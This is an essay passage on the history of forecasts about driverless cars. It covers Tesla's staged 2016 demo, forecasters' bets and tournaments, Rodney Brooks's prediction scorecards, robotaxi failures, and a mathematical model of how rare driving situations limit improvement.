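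Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reported from internal emails that Musk had overseen the film and dictated its opening text. In an email that Gizmodo quotes, he told the team that it was "fine to hardcode some of it" because production code would follow. He also wrote that he would tell the world what the car *would* be able to do, not claim that it could do this on delivery. Yet the opening text and his Twitter message were both in the present tense, so viewers had no way of knowing that the film showed planned capabilities.

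Tesla's filings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles give a rough idea of how often the cars failed. Harris found in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Tesla reported 182 disengagements, when the safety driver had to take over, in 550 miles of autonomous driving in 2016, or about one every three miles. Nearly all came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, is more definite, saying that Tesla drove 96 percent of the miles on three rainy October days, mainly to film advertising footage. The published drive was sunny, so it may not have been typical even of that weekend.

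Even at this failure rate, it was quite possible to film a run without a disengagement. If the route was ten miles long and disengagements came at random, a single run would have had about a 4 percent chance of having none. But 550 miles is enough for 55 runs, and the chance that at least one of them had none is about 87 percent.

Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles in the same year, or one every 5,100 miles. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times and the company reported only the cases in which a later simulation showed that the car would have done something unsafe. But even 10,000 takeovers would be one every 64 miles, compared with one every three miles for Tesla. A four-minute film from each company would not have shown this difference.

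Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, wrote that courts and regulators had yet to decide whether Tesla's conduct was protected speech, careless embellishment or a violation of the law. A forecaster did not need the answer, because even if nobody had mapped or scripted the route and no car had hit a fence during filming, the film would still have shown one good run from an unknown number of tries.

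### Was everyone too optimistic?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remembers disagreement in this period about whether driverless cars would arrive within a few years, although a common account is that everyone wrongly expected them to. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made similar bets about a dozen times, because the people he talked to kept disagreeing with him. He put the probability at 60 percent in April 2016, 50 to 60 percent in mid-2017 and below 50 percent by 2018. He lost all the bets that came due in July 2023, when Phoenix was the only city he thought might meet the terms.

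Almost everyone Christiano had asked thought 50 percent was too high. Three of them, who worked on driverless cars, told him his odds seemed crazy. This is one person's memory of his own acquaintances, and people who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him. But there is other evidence of doubt. In December 2015, when Musk said two years, Leftlane News' *Musk* put the consensus of established carmakers at 2025 to 2030. Uber's chief executive named 2030 the same year. Allyn-Feuer wrote in 2016 that Level 4 cars would not be commercialized, or close to it, by 2021. He counts this forecast as correct, which is right only if Waymo's Phoenix service was too small to qualify.

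Collections of failed predictions underrepresent people who say "not for a long time", because they give no date to check later and a magazine is unlikely to make a headline of their view. Eight of the 31 predictions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected are Musk's. Such collections are good evidence that the most prominent dated predictions were too early, but poor evidence of what a typical engineer or investor believed.

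Christiano's loss is also only weak evidence against him. He gave ten cities a 60 percent chance, so he put the chance of failure at 40 percent. A skeptic who gave ten cities a 20 percent chance would have put it at 80 percent, which is only twice as high, and a dozen bets on nearly the same event amount to roughly one test. In 2023 he thought he should have said 30 to 40 percent, because he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and had given too little weight to the experts' doubts. He also thought that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

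In a comment after that assessment, he gave a median estimate of two and a half years until people could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had first written two years, then changed it within a minute, and told readers to take this as a sign of how stable the number was. In 2026, almost three years later, he found eleven cities on Waymo's website, though he believed a few still had waitlists. He concluded that the ten-city mark would be reached a few months later than he had estimated. He also judged that deployment since 2016 had been faster than most technical people expected but slower than he himself had expected, at around the 20th percentile of his expectations.

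The date of arrival is better evidence about the original forecasts than the lost bets are. Suppose, as a simplification, that each forecaster assumed a constant hazard rate. Christiano's 60 percent by July 2023 then implies 73 percent by mid-2026, and a skeptic's 20 percent implies 27 percent. Arrival around mid-2026 is about one and a half times as probable under Christiano's forecast as under the skeptic's. A forecaster who had said 35 percent, in the middle of the range that Christiano later preferred, would have done about as well as he did. The record is therefore more favorable to his optimism than it was in 2023, but it gives no strong reason to prefer either side.

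### Targets, headlines and prices as forecasts

Christiano traces the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk's statements. Each of these reflects something besides what people expected.

Ford's 2021 target for a driverless car illustrates how companies come to set such dates. In January 2016 its CEO, Mark Fields, told Fortune (2016) that a commercially viable driverless Ford was "still a ways off" and gave no timeline. That August he announced the 2021 target, which he repeated the next January, according to Lui (2017) in *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021*. A month later he was worried about the growing pressure on companies to bring such cars to market in five years, according to John (2017) in *This Is What Scares Ford's CEO About Self-Driving Cars*. Ford may have learned something from its test cars between January and August 2016.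 But BMW and Lyft also named 2021 that year, and a carmaker with no date would have looked as if it were falling behind. When rivals settle on the same year, they may be matching each other, so their agreement adds little evidence that the date is realistic.

Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars show the problem over a longer period. In September 2014 he expected the technology in five or six years. Electrek (2015) noted that he said three years in October 2015 and two in December. At the October event he had suggested measuring progress in AI by whether predictions were moving closer or further away. By that measure, progress was very fast in 2015 but had stopped by 2018 to 2021, when he named the following year every time. In 2019 he promised more than a million self-driving cars within a year. If those four forecasts were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of being right, the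 chance of missing all four would be one in 16. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would be one in 10,000. A forecast that a speaker repeats every year, whether the technology is near or far, has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence that the technology is near.

Musk also attached conditions to his 2015 date. He expected regulators to need about another year after the technology was ready, and five years or more in some places. He defined autonomy as a car less likely than a person to have an accident. His date was therefore a forecast of capability, but the headline was that Tesla vehicles would drive themselves in two years. Headlines about Fields in January 2015 diverged even more. Transport Topics ran a headline in which he predicted driverless cars in five years, and in the same week *Ford CEO* (Geier, 2015) was headlined "we're not ready for self-driving cars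 yet." Both headlines fit his remark at the dinner that another company would probably get there first.

Investors may value a company highly even if they think it will probably fail, because success would be worth so much. An investor who thinks a company has a 10 percent chance of being worth $200 billion, and will otherwise be worth nothing, should value it at $20 billion. Rinehart cites an estimate that companies had invested at least $160 billion in autonomous vehicles by late 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the potential market at roughly $2 trillion a year, and a market that large can justify such spending even when the odds of success are modest.

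A prediction market has fixed terms, so its price is much closer to a forecast. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week*, describes a Polymarket contract on whether Tesla would launch its service by the end of June 2025. Musk had announced the launch in January, and he roughly met his own timetable in late June, when nearly a dozen cars began carrying invited riders in Austin. But the contract excluded invitation-only services, and with hours left its price implied a 2 percent chance. One account had bet about $50,000 on a launch by the deadline, buying 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each. That bet made sense for anyone who put the chance above 12 percent, so the buyer may not have expected the launch to happen in time.

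## How missed deadlines and accidents made forecasts too late

Between 2018 and 2023, a fatal crash, a series of missed deadlines and the failure of two well-funded companies turned many observers against driverless cars. Each event was good evidence about the company involved but weaker evidence about its rivals, and many commentators ignored this difference.

### From one company's failure to a verdict on the field

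On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her almost six seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The investigators also criticized Uber's safety culture.

Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death. Suppose Uber's self-driving cars had driven 3 million miles by the time of their fatal crash. The chance of at least one death in that distance was about 3 percent if the cars were as safe as human drivers, and about 45 percent if they were 20 times as dangerous. A death was therefore about 15 times as likely if the cars were that dangerous, so the crash was evidence that they were. It was evidence about other companies' cars only if those companies shared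 Uber's faults, such as relying on one bored person to watch the road.

Companies then began to miss their deadlines. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded the maker of the Roomba, kept a list of the dates that industry leaders had named by 2017 for autonomous cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) noted that Daimler's chairman had said in 2014 that fully autonomous cars could be ready by 2025. In November 2019, Daimler announced a "reality check" and questioned whether such cars would earn money. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) reported that 12 of 21 dates had passed without success. The count rose to 17 of 23 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022).

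The seventeen missed deadlines are weaker evidence against driverless cars than they look. They ruled out an early arrival and showed that company targets were unreliable, but they did little to distinguish a short delay from a very long one. A carmaker that named 2020 would have missed its date whether the cars arrived in 2024 or in 2044.

In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit and $400 million to the startup Aurora in return for a stake in the company. Brooks called this a sale for minus $400 million, but that leaves out the stake. The deal mainly showed that Uber no longer wanted to pay for the development itself.

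The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had expected self-driving cars to be commonplace by 2020. In June 2021 he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that they would come eventually, but not all at once. Some readers were much more pessimistic. One thought self-driving cars on ordinary streets were at least ten years away, and another that self-driving cars were ten years away "and always will be." By then, Waymo had been giving the public driverless rides in the Phoenix suburbs for eight months.

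A third reader pointed out that the companies' test cars had together driven fewer than 100 million miles and had already killed someone, and concluded that the technology was not ready. Pooling the companies' miles makes the death much weaker evidence. If the total was 50 million miles, cars as safe as human drivers would have had a 39 percent chance of causing at least one death, and cars five times as dangerous a 92 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.3.

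Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless company, Argo AI, in October 2022. Argo had begun driving without a safety driver in Miami and Austin that May, a stage most of its competitors never reached. Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford might not need to develop the technology itself. The closure showed that Argo's owners did not expect a return soon enough to justify the cost. Earlier in October, Bloomberg Businessweek had run a headline that self-driving cars were "going nowhere" after $100 billion, although Cruise was by then charging for driverless rides at night in San Francisco.

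Brooks also became more pessimistic. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023) reports his view that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability" and that progress would be even slower than he had thought five years earlier.

Cruise's suspension had the largest effect on opinion. On August 10, 2023, California regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge fares across San Francisco at all hours. Less than a week later, the city asked the state to pause the approvals, and after several collisions regulators told Cruise to reduce its fleet, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many autonomous vehicle collisions will the California DMV record for October* (2023). In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while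 trying to pull off the road. Brooks (2025) thought that a human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably also have hit her but would not have driven on. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company stopped operating everywhere.

The dragging exposed a fault in Cruise's software, and the company made matters worse by not being frank about what had happened. Waymo kept its permits and continued to carry riders in the same city. Yet in a January 2024 *Los Angeles Times* column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik (2024) wrote that skeptics had been "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Hiltzik also repeated Brooks's statement that no self-driving cars had been deployed. Five months later, Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone.

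General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi program in December 2024, after nearly a decade and $10 billion. It did so because of the time and cost of expanding the business and because of rising competition, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Brooks quotes. The time and cost of expanding are a problem for any robotaxi company, but GM's leaving because of competition is evidence that at least one of its competitors was doing well.

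One company's failure can still hurt the others by frightening investors. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, argued that if Waymo and Zoox both failed, nobody else in the United States would be able to raise enough money, however well the technology worked. This is a good reason to lower a forecast after a closure, but how much to lower it should depend on which companies are left. Argo's closure left Waymo and Cruise, which both had rich parent companies. When Cruise closed, Waymo had just raised $5.6 billion.

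### A year of forecasts about cars

A forecasting tournament is a better record of how opinion moved than commentators' articles, because commentators choose when to write. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, ran one with the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania from July 2017 to August 2018. According to Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde's *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, nearly 1,600 people made nearly 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, nine about electric cars and eight about driverless ones. The table gives the crowd's combined forecasts on the driverless questions.

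| Question | Early forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit before July 2018? | Yes, 75% | Yes, 65% in January | Yes |
| Will a law exempting more driverless cars from safety standards pass by the end of 2017? | Yes, 30% | Fell to 0 | No |
| How many copies of Baidu's driving software will developers have made by March 30, 2018? | Split among three ranges, up to 3,000 | 2,001–3,000 | 2,001–3,000 |
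| Will Waymo launch a public driverless service before July 2018? | Yes, 75% | Yes, 15% | Yes |
| Will General Motors test in New York City before April 2018? | Yes, 70% | Yes, 35% in January, then 0 | No |
| How many accident reports will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Under 10, up to 90% | 10–19, then 20–29 | 26 |
| Will Audi sell a car that drives itself in traffic jams before July 20, 2018? | Yes, near 0 | Yes, 20% in March, then 0 | No |
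| How many companies will hold California permits for driverless testing on July 1, 2018? | One to three, 70% | None, 93% | None |

By Kapoor and colleagues' count, the consensus started out optimistic on six of the eight questions and later turned pessimistic on five of those six. The turn was plainly right on General Motors, accidents and the California permits, but wrong on Waymo. The fifth turn must have been on the lawsuit or on Baidu's software, and both of those ended as the optimists had hoped.

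The Uber crash seems to have changed this crowd's forecasts very little. It happened two weeks before the deadline for General Motors to test in New York, when the forecast was already low because the company was busy in California and winter was a bad time to start. Kapoor and colleagues write that the death put the "nail in the coffin." But the permit question opened a month after the crash, and forecasters still gave about a 70 percent chance that one to three companies would have a permit by July. They abandoned that forecast only in June, when two applications were still pending and the little time remaining was enough to justify the change.

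The crowd reacted too slowly to the accident reports. At first it expected fewer than ten accidents in six months because so few driverless cars were on the road. Companies then reported four in January alone, a rate that implies 24 in six months. The crowd dropped its first forecast but rated 10 to 19 the most likely range until the middle of June, and the final count was 26.

### The electric-car questions

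Forecasters made the same kind of early error about electric cars, with fewer exceptions. The consensus was optimistic at first on five of the nine questions, and it later turned pessimistic on all five. Eight of the nine questions ended at "no" or in the lowest range offered.

The largest error concerned the Model 3, Tesla's first car for the mass market. Tesla said it aimed to deliver 100,000 to 200,000 in the second half of 2017. At first, forecasters put nearly 90 percent of their probability on total deliveries of between 50,000 and 200,000 by July 2018. Then Tesla built just over 200 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017, although Musk had predicted more than 1,600 by September. After more poor figures in January, forecasters put more than 70 percent on a total below 50,000. Tesla had delivered about 28,400 by the deadline.

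The organizers then added a question with narrower ranges, and the crowd was wrong until the end. Forecasters relied on a Bloomberg website that estimated how many Model 3s Tesla was producing, but the question was about how many it had delivered. They became almost certain that the answer was between 36,000 and 43,000, and did not change their minds even when Tesla published its delivery figures. This overoptimism came late in the tournament, between April and July 2018, so the crowd had not simply become pessimistic about everything.

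Chevrolet sold 7,858 of its electric Bolts in the first half of 2018, when early forecasts had centered on 10,000 to 20,000. Toyota sold or leased 743 of its hydrogen-powered Mirais, when early forecasts had favored 1,200 to 1,499. The country had 2,318 public fast-charging stations, about a hundred more than when the question opened, but forecasters had expected 2,400 or more. Forecasters initially gave a chance of around 70 percent that a major carmaker would announce an end date for selling purely gasoline cars. They lowered it to 15 percent in early 2018, and no carmaker made such an announcement.

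The exception was the price of batteries, which fell to an average of $236 per kilowatt-hour in 2017. The crowd had identified the right range early by extending a long trend, assuming that costs would keep falling by 10 to 20 percent a year. On most of the other questions, forecasters started from a company's plans or a recent announcement.

Forecasters were asked whether Tesla would announce a factory in China before July 2018. After a newspaper reported a deal with Shanghai, they initially put the probability at nearly 100 percent, with most of that on a factory without a Chinese partner. Most switched to no when Tesla struggled with production at home. They were right, but Tesla announced the Shanghai factory on July 10, nine days after the deadline, so the outcome did not mean that Tesla had abandoned China.

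Over the whole tournament, becoming more pessimistic was usually right because the crowd's first forecasts were usually too high. The organizers chose topics in the news, and news about a technology often consists of company plans. Questions chosen this way will tend to attract optimistic first forecasts, so the tournament's results cannot establish how often pessimism is right in general.

### The Waymo question and its fine print

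In November 2017, just after Waymo announced its driverless tests in Arizona, Good Judgment asked whether the company would launch a driverless transportation service open to the public before July 2018. The crowd's estimate began near 75 percent, fell to 40 in early December, recovered to 50 by the end of the year and dropped to 25 in January. It then settled at 15 percent and stayed there for more than a month, until Good Judgment resolved the question as yes on March 13, 2018.

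This forecast moved a lot by the movement test described earlier. The squares of its five changes, including the last jump from 15 to 100 percent, add up to about 0.93, while a rational forecaster starting at 75 percent would average 0.19. The squared changes before the resolution already add up to 0.21. A single question proves little, though. Few individuals held the average forecast of 15 percent. Kapoor and colleagues report that almost everyone was above 80 percent for yes or above 80 percent for no. The doubters cited legal liability, general uncertainty and public mistrust. The optimists pointed out that Waymo already had a permit and was running trials in Arizona.

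The question's terms were much looser than its wording suggests. A service counted as open to the public even if it served only Waymo's Early Rider Program, a few hundred people whom Waymo had approved in advance. It could also count as driverless with a Waymo employee in the car as a safety operator, as long as that person was not in the driver's seat.

Waymo did not open a driverless service, in the ordinary sense of the word, to the public until October 2020. Brooks wrote at the start of 2019 that every taxi service announced so far still had a human safety driver on board, which is hard to reconcile with Good Judgment's ruling of March 2018. The crowd's 15 percent was badly wrong on the question as Good Judgment judged it, but about right for what most people would understand by a public driverless taxi. The forecasters had the question's terms and should have used them, but their error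 is poor evidence that they underestimated the technology.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published his forecasts on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave most of them as "no earlier than" a certain year, sometimes adding a year by which he expected the event. Brooks (2018) reasoned that engineers can improve an existing product fairly quickly, but that a product that exists only as a prototype is still a long way off. He recalled that a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had driven itself for 20 kilometers on a freeway in 1987, and that thirty years of slow progress had followed.

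A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event comes too soon. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside every technology would be right about all those that didn't arrive before 2050. So the many predictions that Brooks scores as correct show that he wasn't too pessimistic in those cases, but not that his dates were close. He admits this about several of them and marks some as too optimistic even though they were technically right.

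Brooks's verdicts on his taxi forecasts depend on whether a car that can get help from a remote worker counts as driverless. The table shows how the forecasts score under both definitions, as of November 2026.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | If remotely assisted cars count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in a major US city, with marked stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Correct (Cruise in San Francisco, 2022) | Correct |
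| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Correct (Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in 2026) | Correct |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Likely to be correct | Almost certain to be correct |
| Taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years | Still open |
| Taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Still open | Still open |

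For the forecast in the first row, Brooks's scorecards since January 2022 give the date as 2021, although his original post and the scorecards up to January 2021 give 2022. The change doesn't affect the result, because the first service in a major city came in 2022. If Waymo's October 2020 service counted, he would have been wrong under either date. He excluded it partly because it ran in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb that is only the 84th-largest city in the country, which seems a fair reading of "major."

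The forecast was for 50 cities, while Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas, some of which contain more than one city. The Phoenix area alone includes several of the 100 biggest cities, such as Chandler. Waymo is therefore closer to 50 than it would be if each area counted as one city, but it would still have to grow very quickly to get there by the end of 2027.

The dispute over remote assistance therefore affects only whether the 2032 forecast was accurate. That forecast matters most because most people understand a driverless taxi to be one that goes where its passenger wants. Brooks expected such a service to take at least 14 years, but Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco about six and a half years after he wrote.

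### Does a car with remote help count as driverless?

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had forecast, eight years earlier than he had predicted. Instead of marking his forecast as simply wrong, he created a category called hemming and hawing, for things that look like what he had said would take much longer but are not what companies had promised.

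One reason he gives is that, when he made the forecasts, a self-driving car meant one that needed no human control after being given a destination. Paying remote staff also reduces the savings from removing the driver and could slow expansion. The cars depend on those staff in emergencies. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited too long for an answer and blocked intersections. He adds that Waymo riders can't always choose exactly where to stop, and that it sometimes leaves him half a block from his house, even in the rain.

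One objection is that Brooks rescued his forecast by changing what it meant. In the thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter called his standard so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it, and suspected that even one intervention every thousand miles would not satisfy him. Another thought that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put the questions on an independent forecasting site. The comments are anonymous, but the complaint is reasonable because Brooks wrote the questions and also judges the answers.

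The history of his wording partly supports him. In January 2019, nearly two years before Waymo's public launch, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely," so he did not invent the condition after losing. But he had not mentioned remote staff in his original 2018 post, and the 2019 wording concerned someone *operating* the car. By January 2021 he was rejecting Waymo's service because it had "remote overseers," and he told reporters to ask whether a remote person could intervene in any way, even by telling the car to stop. A service with staff who answer queries from the car meets the 2019 condition on most readings but fails the 2021 one.

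Brooks has also applied the condition unevenly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he decided that Waymo's kind of service could count toward the 50-city forecast, because the world had changed since he wrote it. This made the forecast more likely to fail, though he still expects it to hold. He did not apply the same rule to the 2032 forecast, which fails under it.

The strict standard is hard to apply because nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. Brooks reported in 2025 that a human intervened every one to two miles, while the Hacker News commenter had heard it was more than 100 miles. The number of remote staff allows a rough check. If half of Waymo's 3,000 cars in February 2026 were moving at an average of 15 miles an hour, and each sent a request every two miles, the 70 people on duty would receive about 11,000 requests an hour, or one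 per person every 22 seconds. If Brooks's figure is right, most requests must need only a glance or no reply at all, which makes it harder to describe the staff as drivers.

Brooks has a better defense that he rarely uses. He wrote in his 2018 post that the milestones are about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and that the real test is whether the owners of driverless taxis make money. In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, and he had earlier estimated that it had probably spent more than $10 billion. By this standard the 2032 forecast was still open in January 2026. Unlike the condition about remote staff, this one was in the original post. But it would also disqualify many ordinary technology companies, such as Uber, which lost money for more than a decade after its founding.

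Brooks forecast in 2018 that no taxi service of this kind would exist before 2032. People could ride in one in 2024, so the forecast failed as most readers would have understood it. He can still argue that the economics will prove him right, but that is a separate forecast, and it needs its own date and a stated level of profit.

### Where the pessimists were right

Pessimism about privately owned driverless cars has held up much better. Eighteen of the 20 company predictions on Brooks's list were due by the end of 2025, and he found in January 2026 that none had come true. Many of the predictions were about cars that a family could buy. He notes that "self-driving car" once suggested a car like that and now suggests a taxi, so people who doubted privately owned driverless cars and people who were excited about driverless taxis can both feel they were right.

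Pessimism about specific difficult trips was also justified. In December 2022, Metaculus asked whether an ordinary person could take a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour on January 1, 2024. The forecast from 107 people was 1 percent (*On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take*, 2022), and the answer was no. The trip crosses a long bridge in heavy traffic, and the deadline was only a year away.

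Brooks was right about electric cars for the same reason as the tournament's late pessimists. He had said that they would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. Some people in 2018 took offense at his pessimism, but he now calls the forecast wildly optimistic. The share was below 8.5 percent in 2025, even with a record quarter of 10.5 percent as buyers hurried to use an expiring tax credit.

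Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no such lane where cars drive close together at high speed would exist before 2024. Both forecasts were correct, and neither kind of lane existed by 2026. But he had expected these lanes, along with garages where cars park themselves and city districts closed to human drivers, to be the quick route to driverless travel. He admitted in 2022 that he had been wrong to assume others would see these as the easy first steps. Almost nobody worked on them, because companies had set out to build cars that needed no help from the road. In 2018 he had thought that a car that could mix with ordinary traffic and stop where its passenger wanted would take much longer, but that kind of car reached the public first.

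## How rare situations set the pace

Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about driverless cars concerned rare situations. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of a disco ball somewhere other than a dance floor (Tech Brew, 2026). A given car may never encounter one, but there are so many kinds of rare situations that a fleet keeps encountering them. Engineers call these situations the long tail. How fast a car improves with experience depends on what share of its problems comes from the long tail.

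### A model of the long tail

Suppose that the situations a car's software cannot yet handle are ranked from most to least common, and that situation number k comes up c × k^(−a) times per mile. Here c is the frequency of the most common situation, and a is a number above 1 that sets how quickly the frequencies fall along the list. The smaller a is, the more of the car's trouble comes from rare situations. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each situation as soon as a car first meets it.

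After n miles, the fleet will have met situation k about c × n × k^(−a) times. That number is above one for every situation up to number K = (c × n)^(1/a), so engineers will have fixed roughly the first K situations on the list. The rate at which cars still meet unfixed situations is the sum of the frequencies beyond K, which an integral approximates:

unseen rate ≈ ∫ c k^(−a) dk, from K to infinity, = c × K^(1−a) / (a − 1)

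Substituting the value of K makes this rate proportional to n^(−(1−1/a)). In practice, the fleet will by chance have missed some situations before K and met some beyond it. To account for this, we can multiply each frequency by exp(−c n k^(−a)), the probability that no car has met that situation yet. This changes the constant but not the exponent.

If a is 2, the unseen rate falls with the square root of the miles, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times the miles. If a is 1.5, it falls with the cube root, and the same improvement takes 1,000 times the miles. The table uses the fuller calculation for a car whose most common problem comes up once every 100 miles.

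| Miles driven so far | Miles between unseen situations, a = 2 | Miles between unseen situations, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 260 |
| 1 million | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 100 million | 113,000 | 5,600 |
| 10 billion | 1.1 million | 26,000 |

A company could estimate a from its own logs, using the share of situation types that its fleet has met exactly once. If the model holds, this share is about 1/a, which is half for a = 2 and two thirds for a = 1.5. Outsiders don't have these logs, so they have to guess a.

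Paul Perrone, who founded a robotics company, arrived at similar numbers from a different model. His paper, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024), borrows a formula from military engineering in which a system's failure rate falls as a power of the miles tested. He uses powers between 0.3 and 0.5, which correspond to values of a between about 1.4 and 2. In his worked example, reaching one death per 100 million miles takes about 10^21 test miles with a power of 0.3 and 4 trillion with a power of 0.5. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Perrone assumed the inputs to his example for illustration and did not measure them on a fleet.

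### What optimists missed

Early progress is fast because early miles consist mostly of common situations. In the example with a = 2, the car at first meets a situation it can't handle about every 60 miles. After 10,000 miles engineers have fixed only about 18 situations, but those caused roughly 95 percent of the failures, so the failure rate has fallen almost twentyfold in a few weeks. The next tenfold drop takes until a million miles and the one after that until 100 million, though someone who watched the early drop may expect a similar gain in the next few weeks.

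How many years this takes depends on how fast the fleet grows, so forecasting reliability partly means forecasting how many cars someone will pay for. A fleet that drives a million miles in its first year and never expands would need another 99 years for its next tenfold improvement, even with a = 2. But Waymo's total went from about 50 million driverless miles at the end of 2024 to 271 million in June 2026. At that pace, total miles grow a hundredfold in about four years and a thousandfold in about six.

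The tail can also be much worse than the model assumes. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it would encounter each one about ten times, and engineers could fix them all. The second has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. In the same billion miles, it would encounter only 1 percent of them, and fixing those would lengthen the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

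Before testing, the two cars fail at the same rate. They differ in whether their failures repeat, which neither a demonstration nor a single year's failure count reveals. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving the car and fixing each failure may never be enough if the surprises have a heavy tail.

### 275 million miles without a death

Rare events also make it hard to prove that a car is safe, even if it is. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. For deaths, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without one, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

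Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were equally dangerous, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be exp(−1.09 × n / 100 million). That chance falls to 5 percent at 275 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

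Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND an estimate that showing a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles. It objects that this kind of estimate uses a bell curve, which is inaccurate when deaths are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula for zero deaths.

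Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Their conclusion is little help in predicting when cars will be safe or when regulators will let them carry passengers. Regulators in Arizona and California allowed driverless taxis long before anyone could have passed a 275-million-mile test, and most of the miles then came from the service itself. A forecaster who treated that distance as an entry requirement would have expected the first service far too late.

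A fleet's safety can also be tested much sooner on less severe events. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause a serious injury or death. By the same formula, 14 million miles without such a crash would have been enough to show that a fleet was safer in that respect.

### What pessimists missed

After California expanded robotaxi service, a column in Communications of the ACM complained that the "unknown unknowns seemingly never end" and called it insane to scale up to driving everywhere without solving the problem. Unseen situations never run out in the model either, but the model makes four assumptions that robotaxi companies found ways around: the car has to drive everywhere, every unseen situation is dangerous, nobody can help the car, and each fix covers only one situation.

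A company can choose where and when its cars drive. Waymo's five largest markets, for example, have almost no snow. If only a tenth of the unseen situations can occur inside the service area, the cars immediately meet them a tenth as often. With a = 2, this has the same effect as driving 100 times as many miles. The company can then enlarge the area as the cars improve, so it can carry customers before its cars can drive everywhere.

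The car can also stop somewhere safe when it detects a situation it can't interpret. If it does this in 99 of 100 unfamiliar situations, the dangerous ones become 100 times rarer, which with a = 2 would otherwise take 10,000 times as many miles. But stopping is not always safe. The Cruise car in San Francisco further injured a pedestrian when it tried to pull off the road, and a car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard.

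When a driverless car stops or hesitates in an unfamiliar situation, remote staff can get it moving again by answering a question about what its cameras show. Without them, each such situation would strand a passenger, so a service could be safe but useless.

The last assumption was that each fix covers one situation. When engineers train a neural network on examples of a fallen tree across a road, it may also learn to avoid a fallen lamp post that no car has met. Suppose each fix covers a family of m situations that are about equally common. Situation k then remains a problem only if the fleet has met no member of its family. The chance of that after n miles is exp(−m × c × n × k^(−a)), which is the same as the chance in the original model after m × n miles. So the formula becomes:

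unseen rate ∝ (m × n)^(−(1−1/a))

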